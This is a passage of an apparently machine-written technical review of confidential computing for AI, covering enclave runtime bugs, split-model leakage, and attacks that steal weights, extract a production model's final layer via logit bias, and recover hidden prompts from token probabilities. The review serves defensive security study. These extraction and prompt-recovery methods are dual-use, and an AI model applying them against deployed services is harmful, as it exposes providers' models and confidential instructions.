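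They also require the model to be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one use to the next. This prevents it from passing one person's data to another, but also from counting how often someone has asked. In the millionaires' example, one participant could submit a different number each time, halve the possible range with every answer, and know the other person's exact wealth after 32 answers. The system therefore needs a release budget outside the model as well as a narrow output rule.

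Current hardware makes the stateless requirement difficult to meet. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the TEEs in NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs cannot ensure that no data remains between uses, so operators must take burdensome measures such as switching the GPU off and on again.

### What standards recommend

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, May 2026) recommends in clause 5.2.6 that a platform check the results of AI inference so that nobody can infer sensitive data from them. The clause uses "should", which marks a recommendation in ETSI's documents, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. A platform can therefore comply without such a check.

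The component that ETSI describes for this task in clause B.4.2 instead analyses the queries and samples that people send to a model and judges whether they are malicious. This could catch a customer who sends thousands of strange images to copy the classifier, but it would miss an ordinary question whose answer contains another patient's record, because nothing in the question would look suspicious.

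Clause B.2.8 is more relevant because it recommends that output from the TEE to rich execution environments be "strictly controlled", but it sets no format, precision or maximum number of answers. Clauses B.4.2 and B.2.8 are both in an annex that ETSI labels informative, so neither is binding.

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) gives a more detailed design for information about the model itself. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes while proposals are still under discussion. Das, an independent inventor, is its only author. The September 2026 version is informational, defines no protocol and expires on 10 March 2027.

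Das starts from the principle that "computation is not authority to release". An enclave may compute a value for a legitimate reason, but it needs separate permission to send that value out. The design applies to outputs that contain more information than an ordinary answer, such as log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each next token. For a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the chosen token carries about 17 bits, while a full list of 32-bit log probabilities can carry about 4 million bits.

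In Das's main example, a business partner may receive 100 detailed log-probability responses from a company's model. The system has already released 99 when the partner asks for another:

1. The model computes the response, which stays inside the protected area.
2. A validator checks the model, the type of output, the recipient, the current policy and the number of earlier releases.
3. The system raises the protected count from 99 to 100 and issues a permission for this response only.
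4. A final checkpoint verifies the permission and lets the response out.

If the partner asks for a 101st response, the model may still compute it, but the system issues no permission to release it. Restoring an old copy of the virtual machine leaves the protected count at 100, and the partner cannot reuse the permission for the hundredth response. If two requests arrive when only one release remains, at most one succeeds.

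The checkpoint has to cover every route by which the same information could leave, including debugging tools, shared memory and transfers between GPUs. Das warns that a software gateway can apply the rules but cannot close these routes as reliably as controls in a TEE, an accelerator's firmware or a chip.

One permission can cover a limited batch of tokens, so the system does not have to update the count for every token. The total can also be split among several GPUs. For example, a total of 100 releases could be divided among four GPUs, 25 each, so they would not need to coordinate before every release.

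Das does not try to restrict the ordinary answers a company chooses to provide, although customers can train a rival model on those too.

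## Do enclave programs release more than they should?

A hostile host can often make an enclave program release more than its author intended. Researchers have found errors that allow this in development kits from Intel, Microsoft and Google and in the TEE software on widely used phones. Those who want a separate check say these errors prove that attested code is not enough. Others rely on attested code and reply that better tools can remove such errors. The researchers counted bugs in their surveys but did not measure how often a working AI service leaks data.

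### What the surveys counted

*A Tale of Two Worlds* (Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues, 2019) examines the source code of eight enclave runtimes. A runtime is the library between the host and the developer's code. It prepares the processor when the host enters the enclave, checks the addresses and sizes that the host supplies, and cleans up before control returns to the host. The researchers assumed that the developer's code had no memory bugs, so they counted only errors in the runtime, which should protect that code.

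They found 35 vulnerabilities of ten kinds, with at least one in every runtime. Five received entries in CVE, the public database of security flaws. CCC's *Ramming Enclave Gates*, a 2020 conference talk on the same line of research, raised the totals to more than 40 vulnerabilities of 11 kinds.

In *SoK* (2020), Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues collected 207 TrustZone bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018. Most were about systems from Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, Nvidia and Linaro. The researchers classified 187 bugs as implementation mistakes, and in 121 of these the software handled input or output values wrongly. About half of the 121 were in trusted applications, and most of the others were in the small operating system beneath them.

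Of the 124 bugs with CVE entries, 53 had a critical severity score, and 52 of those were in Qualcomm's TEE. Cerdeira and colleagues warn, however, that Qualcomm may report its bugs more diligently. They also found that TEE systems often lacked defences standard in ordinary operating systems. For example, most did not place programs at random memory addresses, and this omission makes bugs easier to exploit.

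Some bugs only corrupt the enclave's memory, and others reveal a little data through a side channel. But an attacker who takes control of the program can send out anything it can read, and Van Bulck and colleagues extracted complete encryption keys from test enclaves.

### How the data gets out

Many of the errors involve addresses. An SGX enclave can read and write the memory of the application around it, so the host gives the enclave the address of a request and an address for the answer. A hostile host can supply an address inside the enclave instead. The enclave can read that memory even though the host cannot, so if it does not check the address, it may process its own secrets as the host's input.

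Van Bulck and colleagues found this error in Graphene-SGX and SGX-LKL, two runtimes that run unmodified Linux programs in enclaves. Neither checked where a program's start-up arguments were in memory. In a test on Graphene-SGX, a program that only printed its arguments printed secrets from the enclave.

Unchecked sizes cause similar problems. *Finding Missing Input Validation in TEEs via LLM-Assisted Symbolic Execution* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a function in an open-source cryptographic library that copied as many bytes as the ordinary system requested, when it should have copied at most 512. Adding a two-line check fixed the problem.

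Even a correct check can leak data if it runs too late. For text arguments, Intel's wrapper used to count the characters before checking whether the text was outside the enclave. It rejected addresses inside the enclave, but by then the host could have worked out which bytes there were zero by watching the counting. Van Bulck and colleagues used this leak to recover an encryption key after an average of 881 encryptions. Intel has since moved the counting outside the enclave, so the wrapper can check the address immediately.

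The host can also change a value after the enclave has checked it, in the time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack described earlier. Cerdeira and colleagues cite such a bug in an Nvidia trusted application for copy-protected media. The bug could give an attacker higher privileges.

A program can release too much even when every address is correct. Compilers often leave unused bytes between the fields of a record so that each field starts at a convenient address. If the classifier returned a one-byte code for the finding and a four-byte score, the record would typically take up eight bytes, three of them unused. A program that copies out the whole record also copies whatever was left in those three bytes, which might be part of a key or of another patient's data.

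Intel's wrapper fills the answer buffer with zeros so that old data doesn't leak. Van Bulck and colleagues found that the host could set a processor flag that made this operation run backwards. The wrapper then cleared the memory preceding the buffer instead, and could copy the buffer out with its old contents. Microsoft's kit also failed to reset the flag.

Processor registers can also hold leftover data. When an SGX enclave exits normally, its software has to clear them. SGX-LKL relied on a standard C function that saves registers but does not clear them all, so the researchers could read an encryption key from the registers after the exit.

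When the host interrupts an enclave, the processor saves and clears nearly all the registers, but the timing of the interruption can still cause harm. *SIGY* (2024) describes how a host can send false signals that make an enclave run its signal-handling code at any moment, even if the application has no bugs. In related work, researchers tested 14 enclave frameworks for errors in handling exceptions and found 10 vulnerable. They could read private enclave memory on two widely used frameworks.

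Programs can also leak data through shared hardware. Qualcomm's TEE once let a trusted application read data from a connection that another had opened on the SPI bus, which links a processor to devices such as fingerprint sensors. Debugging features can leak data too. Cerdeira and colleagues describe a function in Huawei's TEE that copied details of a trusted application's memory into ordinary memory, where an attacker used them to prepare a larger attack.

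### Twelve published leaks

Allaqband and colleagues built KingsGuard, the processor that tracks secret data in hardware, in response to 12 published attacks. They trace nine to software and three to hardware:

| Cause | Leaks | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 6 | Software |
| Data changed between check and use | 3 | Software |
| Exception handling that an attacker can interrupt | 1 | Hardware |
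| Shared bus | 1 | Hardware |
| Shared register | 1 | Hardware |

The division is debatable. Cerdeira and colleagues class the shared-bus case, the Qualcomm flaw, as a configuration mistake in software. The shared-register case concerns Apple's M1 processor, where two ordinary programs could use a register to communicate secretly. Allaqband and colleagues infer that an enclave could leak data the same way.

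The table also gives little indication of how common leaks are. Two of the memory attacks can be successive steps in one attack on Qualcomm phones. Another two are methods for exploiting a memory bug and assume the enclave already has one.

The list is more useful for comparing defences, because Allaqband and colleagues describe what each earlier approach missed:

| Earlier defence | What it helps against | What it misses |
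|---|---|---|
| Dividing the enclave into compartments | An attack spreading from one compartment to another | Leaks from a compartment that holds the secret |
| Checking the path the program took | Attacks that divert the program | Changes between check and use that leave the path intact, and shared registers and buses |
| Checking the path and the enclave's state | Both diversions and changes between check and use | Shared registers and buses |
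| Tracking secret data in software | Secrets copied directly to outside memory | Secrets encoded in memory addresses, and shared registers and buses |

They say KingsGuard stops all 12 attacks. Their security analysis supports this with a short worked example for each of four attack types, but the experiments described earlier covered only two of them. The evidence that earlier defences have gaps is therefore stronger than the evidence that KingsGuard closes them all.

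### Can better engineering remove the errors?

The surveys' findings are also a problem for advocates of a separate check. Like such a check, a runtime is a protective layer that specialists write once for many applications, and all 35 of the 2019 vulnerabilities were in runtimes. A software sandbox also has to accept requests from the host and copy results out, so its developers could make the same mistakes.

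People who trust attested code prefer a boundary small enough to review completely. Microsoft's kit had eight built-in functions that the host could call without the generated wrappers. Van Bulck and colleagues audited all eight and found that most handled addresses carefully, but one had a critical error. A complete review was feasible here, although Microsoft's developers had missed the error.

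A short list of functions does not help if developers bypass the checks. The developers of Google's Asylo kit had used the "user_check" marking to turn off Intel's automatic checking in 14 places, and in several of them they had not written the replacement checks this required.

Memory-safe languages prevent many errors inside a program, but they cannot guarantee that an address from the host is valid. The security company Fortanix wrote its runtime in Rust, a memory-safe language. The runtime reset the flag that Intel's and Microsoft's kits had failed to reset, but Van Bulck and colleagues still found weaknesses in the software. One led to a security patch in the Rust compiler.

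Automated tools can search more code than human reviewers can. Many use symbolic execution, which treats the host's inputs as unknowns, follows the possible paths through a program and calculates which inputs would cause an error. *TeeRex* (2020) used this method to find vulnerabilities in enclaves from Intel, Baidu and WolfSSL, and in fingerprint software on popular laptops.

In 2024, researchers used symbolic execution on 11 SGX runtimes and found 200 previously unreported vulnerable code locations, along with 69 known ones. Goossens and Van Bulck adapted the same tool to smaller processors in *Principled Symbolic Validation of Enclaves on Low-End Microcontrollers*. Another 2024 project found 70 previously unknown vulnerabilities in trusted operating systems from Samsung and two other vendors by feeding them large numbers of generated inputs. These results show that tools are getting better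 at finding errors, and that many errors remained five years after the 2019 survey.

Language models may make such searches cheaper. The system that Ma and colleagues built works in three steps:

1. An analysis of the source code finds places where the program copies data without comparing the length to the size of the buffer.
2. GPT-5 writes a small imitation of the TEE around each suspicious function, so that the function can run on an ordinary computer.
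3. A symbolic execution program looks for an input that gets past the missing check.

The system found 24 of 26 known errors at an average cost of about $0.05 each. It missed the other two because its first step did not pick out the relevant code. Ma and colleagues report no false alarms, but all 26 test cases contained a real error, so the experiment could hardly have produced any. The experiment also covered only missing checks, so it does not show how many errors of other kinds the system would miss.

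### What a proof would cover

A machine-checked proof can give a stronger guarantee than a search for bugs, which may miss some. The proof shows that the code has a mathematically defined property, for example that the enclave writes to outside memory only through a short list of permitted functions, whatever the host sends. A computer program checks each step of the proof.

If the proof applies to the compiled machine code, reviewers do not have to trust the compiler, and attestation can confirm that the server started the code that the proof covers. Such a proof would rule out writes to a wrong address outside the permitted functions. It would rule out data left in registers only if the property also covered registers.

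The proof would not cover the meaning of the data the program passes to a permitted function, so another patient's record could still leave with a finding, as it could through KingsGuard's authorised paths.

A proof also relies on a description of how the processor behaves. If the description leaves out timing, caches or shared registers, the proof does not rule out leaks through them. Larger programs are harder to prove things about, and Cerdeira and colleagues found that most TEE kernels were considerably larger than seL4, a small operating system kernel with a formal proof. Current proofs can also be partial, like the one for EVOLVE's monitor.

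### What public bodies advise

A TEE does not fix a program's vulnerabilities, so ETSI says that ideally only programs that have passed a check and are free of vulnerabilities should run in one. Given the development kits' record, few developers could be sure of meeting that standard.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is more sceptical. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that the technology is "not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system". Confidential computing does not protect an application that is vulnerable or badly configured. Small enclaves are easier to review, but developers often lose this advantage by putting a whole application and a library operating system inside.

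ANSSI also questions whether customers can check everything that runs. Cloud providers usually supply the first code that runs in their confidential virtual machines, and often do not let customers review it. According to ANSSI, no cloud provider in 2025 offered a service that let customers audit the whole start-up process. Even a flawless classifier would therefore depend on code that the hospital could not inspect. Apple partly addresses this objection by publishing its Private Cloud Compute software.

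ANSSI recommends confidential computing as an additional layer of defence and says that customers should not rely on it against a hostile cloud provider. If customers have to consider attacks from the host, ANSSI tells them to attest all the code before releasing secrets and to treat every input from the host as untrusted.

### What would settle the matter

The surveys mostly cover SGX runtimes and phones, whereas Meta's AI service and Apple's extension to Google Cloud use confidential virtual machines. The programs inside these machines are much larger, and the host can attack them through virtual devices and interrupts. Trail of Bits' audit of Meta's service lists 28 issues, which is evidence that a carefully built product can have flaws, but it doesn't measure how often such programs leak data.

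A better test would compare deployed AI enclaves that have verified boundaries with others that had only an ordinary review. Testers in full control of the host would attack both groups for the same length of time and record every release the policy did not allow. They would then repeat the attacks with a sandbox or taint tracking in place.

The separate check would be hard to justify if it stopped almost nothing in the verified enclaves. If it stopped many leaks there, the proofs would be missing something important. The testers would also have to inspect what the permitted answers contained.

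## Do intermediate results reveal the model or its inputs?

The leaks in the previous section came from mistakes, but a split model sends data to the host on purpose. Whether this is safe depends on what must stay secret, because a scheme can protect the company's weights but expose the hospital's X-rays, or the reverse. Most experiments have tested whether the exposed part reveals the model, and it usually has. Fewer have tested whether it reveals the user's input, but they suggest that unmasked values reveal much of it.

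### How a public model helps a thief

Companies often download a public model and train it further on their own data. A thief can download the same public model. The designers of DarkneTZ and Magnitude, two of the split schemes described earlier, had tested them only against thieves who did not do this. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang and colleagues gave the thief a public model and attacked five schemes as follows:

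1. The thief works out the network's architecture from the exposed part and the answers, then takes a public model with the same architecture.
2. The thief copies the exposed weights into it. Layers hidden in the TEE keep their public weights.
3. The thief sends the protected model some images, fewer than 1% of the number in its training data, and trains the copy on the labels that come back.
4. To infer membership, the thief trains another program to judge from the copy's confidence scores whether an image was in the original training data.

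The main tests used three image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16), each trained on four datasets, which gave 12 cases. When the whole model was inside the trusted execution environment, the attacker received only labels and could not copy any private weights.

| Protection | Copy's accuracy, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy relative to full enclosure, average | Membership inference accuracy, average |
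|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 4.28 times | 70% |
| ShadowNet | 92% | 4.28 times | 70% |
| Serdab | 94% | 4.03 times | 67% |
| DarkneTZ | 88% | 3.92 times | 64% |
| Magnitude | 90% | 3.91 times | 62% |
| SOTER | 93% | 3.76 times | 58% |
| Full enclosure | 20% | 1 | 50% |

Against full enclosure, the attacker did no better than guessing, which gives 50% in the last column, so full enclosure revealed nothing about membership in this test. ShadowNet, which disguises the weights it exposes, did no better on average than no protection. Using the public model, the attacker recovered 95% of ShadowNet's disguised weights.

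The factor of about four depends partly on the small number of queries. A thief who sent many more images would make a better copy of a fully enclosed model, and the factor would shrink. The split schemes would still offer little protection, because the copies stolen from them were already nearly as accurate as the originals.

### Why no split point was both safe and cheap

One remedy is to keep more of the network inside the TEE. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the computation had to move inside before the attacks did no better than when the whole network was there. When they enclosed AlexNet's layers starting from the output layer, 39% of the computation was enough for two of the datasets, but the other two needed 100%.

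On average over the 12 cases, the four adjustable schemes had to keep between 82% and 95% of the computation inside the TEE to prevent model stealing. The researchers put a TEE's speed at about a thirtieth of a GPU's. At that ratio, keeping 82% of the work inside saves only about 17% of the time needed to run everything there, even if moving data takes no time.

Membership inference was easier to stop. Doing so meant enclosing the layers nearest the output, which made up 17% of the computation on average and only 3% in one case. A split that protects the patients in the training data can therefore leave the company's model exposed.

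The researchers found no rule that predicted which split would be safe, so a designer would have to attack every combination of model and dataset to find a safe one. They attribute this to the company training the whole network on private data before dividing it, because the training changes weights in every layer.

*TensorShield* (2025) makes a more favorable case for dividing a trained model. It selects the critical groups of weights in each network and encloses only those. In tests of four image classifiers on four datasets, inference was on average 4.3 times as fast as with a system that encloses the whole model, while the accuracy of the attacks stayed almost the same. The results suggest that a careful choice of weights for each model can work, but the evidence comes from particular attacks, as it did for the earlier schemes.

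### Keeping every private weight inside

Zhang and colleagues proposed TEESlice, a system that divides the network before any private training instead of after. The backbone is a public model whose weights never change. The company trains only small additional parts, called slices, which take the output of one backbone layer and feed a later one. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds.

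Training starts with many slices and gives each an importance score. It then repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's. The remaining slices run in the TEE along with the non-linear steps. The GPU runs the backbone's matrix multiplications on inputs that the enclave masks with fresh random numbers, and the enclave can check the results as Slalom does.

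Copies stolen from TEESlice were on average 1.23 times as accurate as those stolen under full enclosure, and membership inference did no better than guessing. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the stolen copy reached 31% accuracy, compared with 20% under full enclosure. The researchers consider this equal protection. In another test, with 50 to 30,000 queries, they found no statistically significant difference. That does not prove the protection is equal, but there is reason to expect it to be, because the exposed weights are public and the attacker could have downloaded them anyway.

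TEESlice kept about 5% of the computation inside the TEE, less than a tenth of what the other schemes needed to prevent model stealing. Its advantage was smaller for membership inference, where enclosing the last layers required keeping 17% inside. On a desktop computer with SGX and an ordinary GPU, TEESlice processed 41 to 86 images per second, compared with 1.6 to 7.7 for full enclosure and 103 to 495 for the unprotected GPU. These speeds exclude the time spent preparing the masks, which TEESlice does beforehand.

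The approach also worked on BART, a language model. Stolen copies of the model averaged 55.5% accuracy on three tasks under TEESlice, 56.1% under full enclosure, and 81.5% without protection. Li and colleagues later extended the approach to large language models by putting the private training into LoRA adapters, and report the same level of protection as full enclosure.

TEESlice depends on several assumptions:

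- A public model must exist that suits the task. The company also has to train its model this way from the start, since TEESlice cannot protect weights that private data has already changed throughout the network.
- The model returns only a label. The researchers checked 24 popular Android apps and found that all of them did, but the hospital's classifier also returns a score.
- The TEE has no side channels.
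- The enclave never reuses a mask.

If the last assumption fails, the host can see the values that enter and leave the backbone's layers. Those values could reveal the user's input and help a thief reconstruct the slices between them.

### Seeing through disguised weights

A company that wants to protect an existing model can disguise its weights instead. Attacks in 2025 and 2026 showed that disguises that take little computation fail when the thief has the public model the company started from. ArrowMatch, published in 2025, exploits the weakness described earlier by matching shuffled and scaled rows to public ones that have the same direction (the proportions of their numbers). It then uses labelled answers to estimate the rows' original sizes.

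The same researchers designed ArrowCloak to stop this attack. In the earlier example, it used the secret vector (1, 2) to turn the row (2, 3) into (6, 11). Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives 1 for both rows, because the same calculation gives 0 for (1, 2) and all its multiples. A thief who knows the secret vector's direction can therefore cancel the mask this way and compare what remains. Only one number remains from a two-number row, but rows in BERT-base, a small language model, have at least 768 numbers, so at least 767 remain.

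*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* shows how an attacker can find the mask's direction. The mask moves every row along the same line, so the released rows vary most along that line, which a standard matrix calculation can identify. The estimate was off by at most 0.032 degrees. The attack then matches the rows with the public model, estimates each row's scale and mask, and removes both. It needs no queries and took less than 12 seconds on BERT-base. In all six tests, it put at least 99.9% of the rows back in the right place. For the three classifiers tested, the reconstructed model gave the same answer as the original on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

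Zhou and colleagues attacked a wider range of disguises. Some schemes regularly change their secret keys, which is meant to improve security but gives the host several disguised versions of the same weights. Their attack, Collapse, relies on comparing four of these versions. It lines up the rows, works out which part of each version comes from the changing mask, and subtracts it. It then uses the public model and a little labelled data to restore the scale.

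The researchers tested five published systems and a combination of their methods on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The stolen copies averaged 90.0% to 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for unprotected models and 62.5% under full enclosure. The researchers' own stronger disguise reduced the average to 62.2% against the unadapted attack, although in one test the copy reached 67%, compared with 51% under full enclosure.

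A designer could instead add more secret vectors to ArrowCloak. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* measures how well this works for BERT-base on SST-2, a task that classifies film reviews as positive or negative:

| Secret vectors | Stolen copy agrees with the original | Arithmetic in the TEE to remove the mask, relative to full enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
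| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

With two possible answers, 48% agreement is no better than guessing. But when the mask is strong enough to reduce agreement to that level, the TEE does as much arithmetic to remove it as it would to run the protected layers itself. This type of mask is therefore secure only when using the GPU no longer saves the TEE any computation.

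### Masks from a small precomputed set

Saini and colleagues' attack on reused masks does not need a public model, so it also threatens a model that a company trained from scratch. They studied a version of TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the weights and has the enclave shuffle the data to match. The enclave masks the shuffled data before releasing it, using ten precomputed masks as a shortcut.

The attacker controls the device and can choose what enters this masking step:

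1. The attacker submits zeros, so only the shuffled mask comes out. After slightly more than ten attempts, the attacker has enough samples to describe every mask the enclave can produce.
2. The attacker calculates a filter that removes any mask of this kind.
3. The attacker submits a list with a single 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. The filtered output shows where the shuffle sent the 1.
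4. The attacker repeats this for every position and so learns the whole shuffle, which unlocks the weights.

Recovering one layer's shuffle took 14,346 queries and about six minutes for LLaMA-3 8B, and about 100 minutes for a model with 405 billion parameters. The attack failed with fewer than ten samples in step 1 and always succeeded once the attacker had characterised all the masks. Using more masks made the attack take proportionally longer but did not prevent it, and neither did choosing a random subset of masks each time. The stolen model scored 82.34% on a set of mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran 13 times as fast because it no longer needed the TEE.

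The researchers attacked simulations of the protocol, not a commercial product. Fresh masks would avoid the flaw but bring back the long delays described earlier. ArrowCloak's secret vectors involve much the same choice between speed and safety.

Precomputed sets also weaken SOTER and TSQP, which mix hidden test inputs into the GPU's work to catch false results. Saini and colleagues showed that a host can recognise the tests, return correct results for them and alter all the others. A falsified finding could then pass the hospital's check.

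### Recovering the user's input

Most of the schemes that disguise weights assume that the attacker owns the device. If the owner is also the user, there is no need to hide the input from them. SOTER sends each layer's input to the GPU unmasked and changes only the weights. In TransLinkGuard, the shuffles cancel out in the attention step, so the GPU holds the same queries, keys and values as in the unprotected model. This exposure would be harmless on the hospital's own computer, but on a rented server the cloud provider could read this data.

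Slalom reverses the exposure by masking the inputs and revealing the weights. Reusing masks would remove the inputs' protection too. In the LLaMA example, each masked list has 14,336 numbers, so an attacker who filtered out ten reused masks would lose information about the input in only ten dimensions.

Text is especially vulnerable because a prompt consists of tokens from a fixed list. A language model begins by replacing each token with a row of numbers from a table. If the row leaves the enclave unmasked and the table is public, the host can look up the token. Values from deeper layers depend on several tokens, but in most chatbot models the values at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it. A host that has the weights, including one that stole them, could therefore guess the prompt one token at a time by running the model on each candidate and keeping the one whose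 values match. With 128,000 possible tokens, a 100-token prompt would take at most 12.8 million trials.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues showed that this danger is practical by recovering about 80% of a prompt from unmasked values. Adding random noise stopped a trained attacker, but they tested only one kind of attacker.

An experiment with images gave similar results. *PrivDNN* (2026) describes a system that encrypts part of a network and does not use a TEE. The researchers gave a curious model owner all the outputs of the network's second layer. A trained neural network could reconstruct the input images from the plain outputs. When the client multiplied the outputs by a random value, the attack recovered nothing recognisable, even if the owner tried to undo the scaling, and another type of attack also failed. However, the researchers judged the reconstructions by eye. If the client multiplied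 all the outputs by the same random number, their proportions would survive, and the attacks on disguised weights show how much proportions can reveal.

### Enclosing the accelerator instead

If the accelerator is also inside the protected area, nobody has to decide which values may leave for it. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that confidential mode on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs adds less than 7% to the time for most language-model queries, and almost nothing for larger models and longer texts. A cloud provider with these GPUs therefore has little reason to split a model between protected and unprotected hardware.

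Phones may have a similar option. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) criticises split schemes for leaving some layers exposed or spending too much time on disguises. It instead gives an enclave direct control of the phone chip's AI accelerator, which added almost no delay on a commercially available chip. The prototype protects the model from hostile software but not from someone who tampers with the hardware, as a phone's owner could. Splitting is still relevant for consumer GPUs without a TEE and where the owner has physical access.

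### What a proof would have to cover

A proof that a particular split is safe would have to show that the host could have produced everything it sees using only public information and the answers it is allowed to have. Slalom's fresh masks come close to this standard for the user's input, but none of the lightweight methods for disguising weights has met it.

ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering its weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, the problem of finding secret numbers from equations that contain small random errors. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard. To rely on it, the designers had to show that any method of breaking ArrowCloak would also solve Learning with Errors. According to *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, they only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation in a similar form. They also checked whether the differences between the private and public weights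 resembled the required errors. All 73 protected layers of BERT passed this check, yet the attack still matched every row correctly.

Mao and colleagues make the stronger claim that Amulet, which disguises the whole network in advance, produces disguised weights and intermediate results that carry no information about the original weights. Their proof sketch considers each layer separately and concludes that the complete network is secure too. This conclusion needs further justification because the layers' disguises are related, and the host sees all the disguised layers. The GPU can run the layers in sequence only if the disguise on one layer's output fits the next layer's input.

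A proof must also state what the attacker knows and can do. Judging by the recent attacks, it should cover a host that has the original public model, chooses its own inputs and keeps everything it receives, even after the keys change. It should also allow the host to return false results, whereas Zhou and colleagues assume that the host follows the protocol. They count a theft as successful if the copy's accuracy is within five percentage points of the original's. A copy six points less accurate might still be worth stealing, so a comparison with full enclosure would be a stricter test.

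TEESlice may be the easiest of these designs to prove secure for both the model and the input, because if every mask is fresh, the host sees only public weights and numbers that look random. The proof would still have to account for what the host can learn from the slices' sizes and positions and from the timing of each exchange.

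## Do permitted answers still reveal secrets?

Answers that the release policy allows can reveal secrets even when the enclave has no bugs and nothing else leaves it. Researchers have recovered models, hidden prompts and facts about training data from such answers, although this usually takes more queries when each answer contains less information.

Encryption limits what the host can learn to an answer's size, its timing and whatever leaks through the shared hardware, but the authorised recipient, such as the hospital, can read the answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore say that keeping a model confidential also requires defences against people who try to extract its weights from the deployed service. The host can also open a customer account and study the model by asking it questions, although this would not reveal other customers' X-rays.

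### Answers with full scores

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked prediction services from Amazon and BigML. Both returned a precise confidence score with each label. Amazon's service used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant β, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

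score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*x* + β))

An attacker can reverse the conversion, because ln(score / (1 − score)) equals *w*·*x* + β. Each answer then gives one equation, and a model with *d* inputs needs only *d* + 1 answers. For example, take a model with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and β = 0.5:

| Input | Exact score | Sum recovered | Score to two decimals | Sum recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
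| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.50 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

The first row gives β, and subtracting β from the other two rows gives the weights. With rounded scores, the attacker gets 1.95 and −0.98 instead of 2 and −1. Rounding to two decimals sharply reduces the information in each answer but hardly hinders this attack.

On Amazon's service, the researchers copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost $0.07. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. BigML used decision trees, where each path ends in a score that is often unique. The researchers changed one input at a time and watched the score to find where the paths divided. They copied one tree exactly with 1,150 queries. On both services, they attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

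Withholding the scores made the attacks slower. For classifiers with more than two labels, making a copy that agreed with the original on over 99.9% of inputs took 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as with scores. A limit of 10,000 answers would have stopped most of these attacks but not the one that needed only 650 queries, and a busy hospital might need more answers than that limit allows for its own patients. The models were also tiny. The digit classifier had 650 parameters, and nobody can solve for the weights of a large neural network this easily.

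### The final layer of a language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of much larger models. A language model's last step is to multiply an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix *W* to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *h* fixed lists. If *h* were 2, an attacker with two independent lists of scores could build every other list from them. In the models the paper discusses, *h* is a few thousand, while the vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens.

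The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker sends many random prompts and collects the full list of scores for each.
2. The attacker counts how many of the lists are independent. The count stops growing at *h*, which reveals the model's width.
3. A standard matrix calculation then gives *W*, except for an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that mixes its columns.

OpenAI's service returned only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. But customers could set a "logit bias", a number the service added to the score of any token they chose. The researchers used it to raise four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fifth token whose score stayed the same, and subtracted the bias. They repeated this until they had a score for every token.

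Extracting the final layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. For one version of gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers found the width for about $200 and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost less than $2,000, but they did not do it. OpenAI confirmed the widths were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Even if the probabilities are hidden, a customer who can set the bias can raise a token's score until that token becomes the answer, and the bias this takes reveals the original score. The best version of this attack needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the probabilities were visible. A release policy therefore has to restrict what customers may ask for as well as what the enclave returns. Removing the bias setting, or replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, would have stopped the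 attack. A cap of 100 detailed responses, as in Das's example, would also have stopped it if customers could not get around the cap with extra accounts.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers and no immediate practical harm from stealing this layer.

### Hidden prompts

Suppose the company adds a language model that writes X-ray reports, and puts confidential instructions in front of every request. The hospital never sees the instructions, but the answers depend on them.

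Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) recovered hidden prompts from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token (*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*). They trained a second network on 2 million prompts to infer the prompt from these probabilities. The probabilities depend on only *h* internal numbers, so the attacker needs just over *h* probabilities at each step. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that would be about 4,600 out of 100,277. A policy that released only 5% of the probabilities could therefore give this attacker as much information as releasing all of them.

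The table compares the method with an earlier one that uses only the model's text:

| Target model | Hidden prompts | Recovered exactly, from probabilities | Recovered exactly, from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Similar to the training prompts | 51% | 21% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Requests for code | 60% | 17% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Conversations | 13% | 1% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Similar to the training prompts | 33% | Not reported |
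| Llama 3 Instruct | Requests for code | 22% | Not reported |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Conversations | 5% | Not reported |

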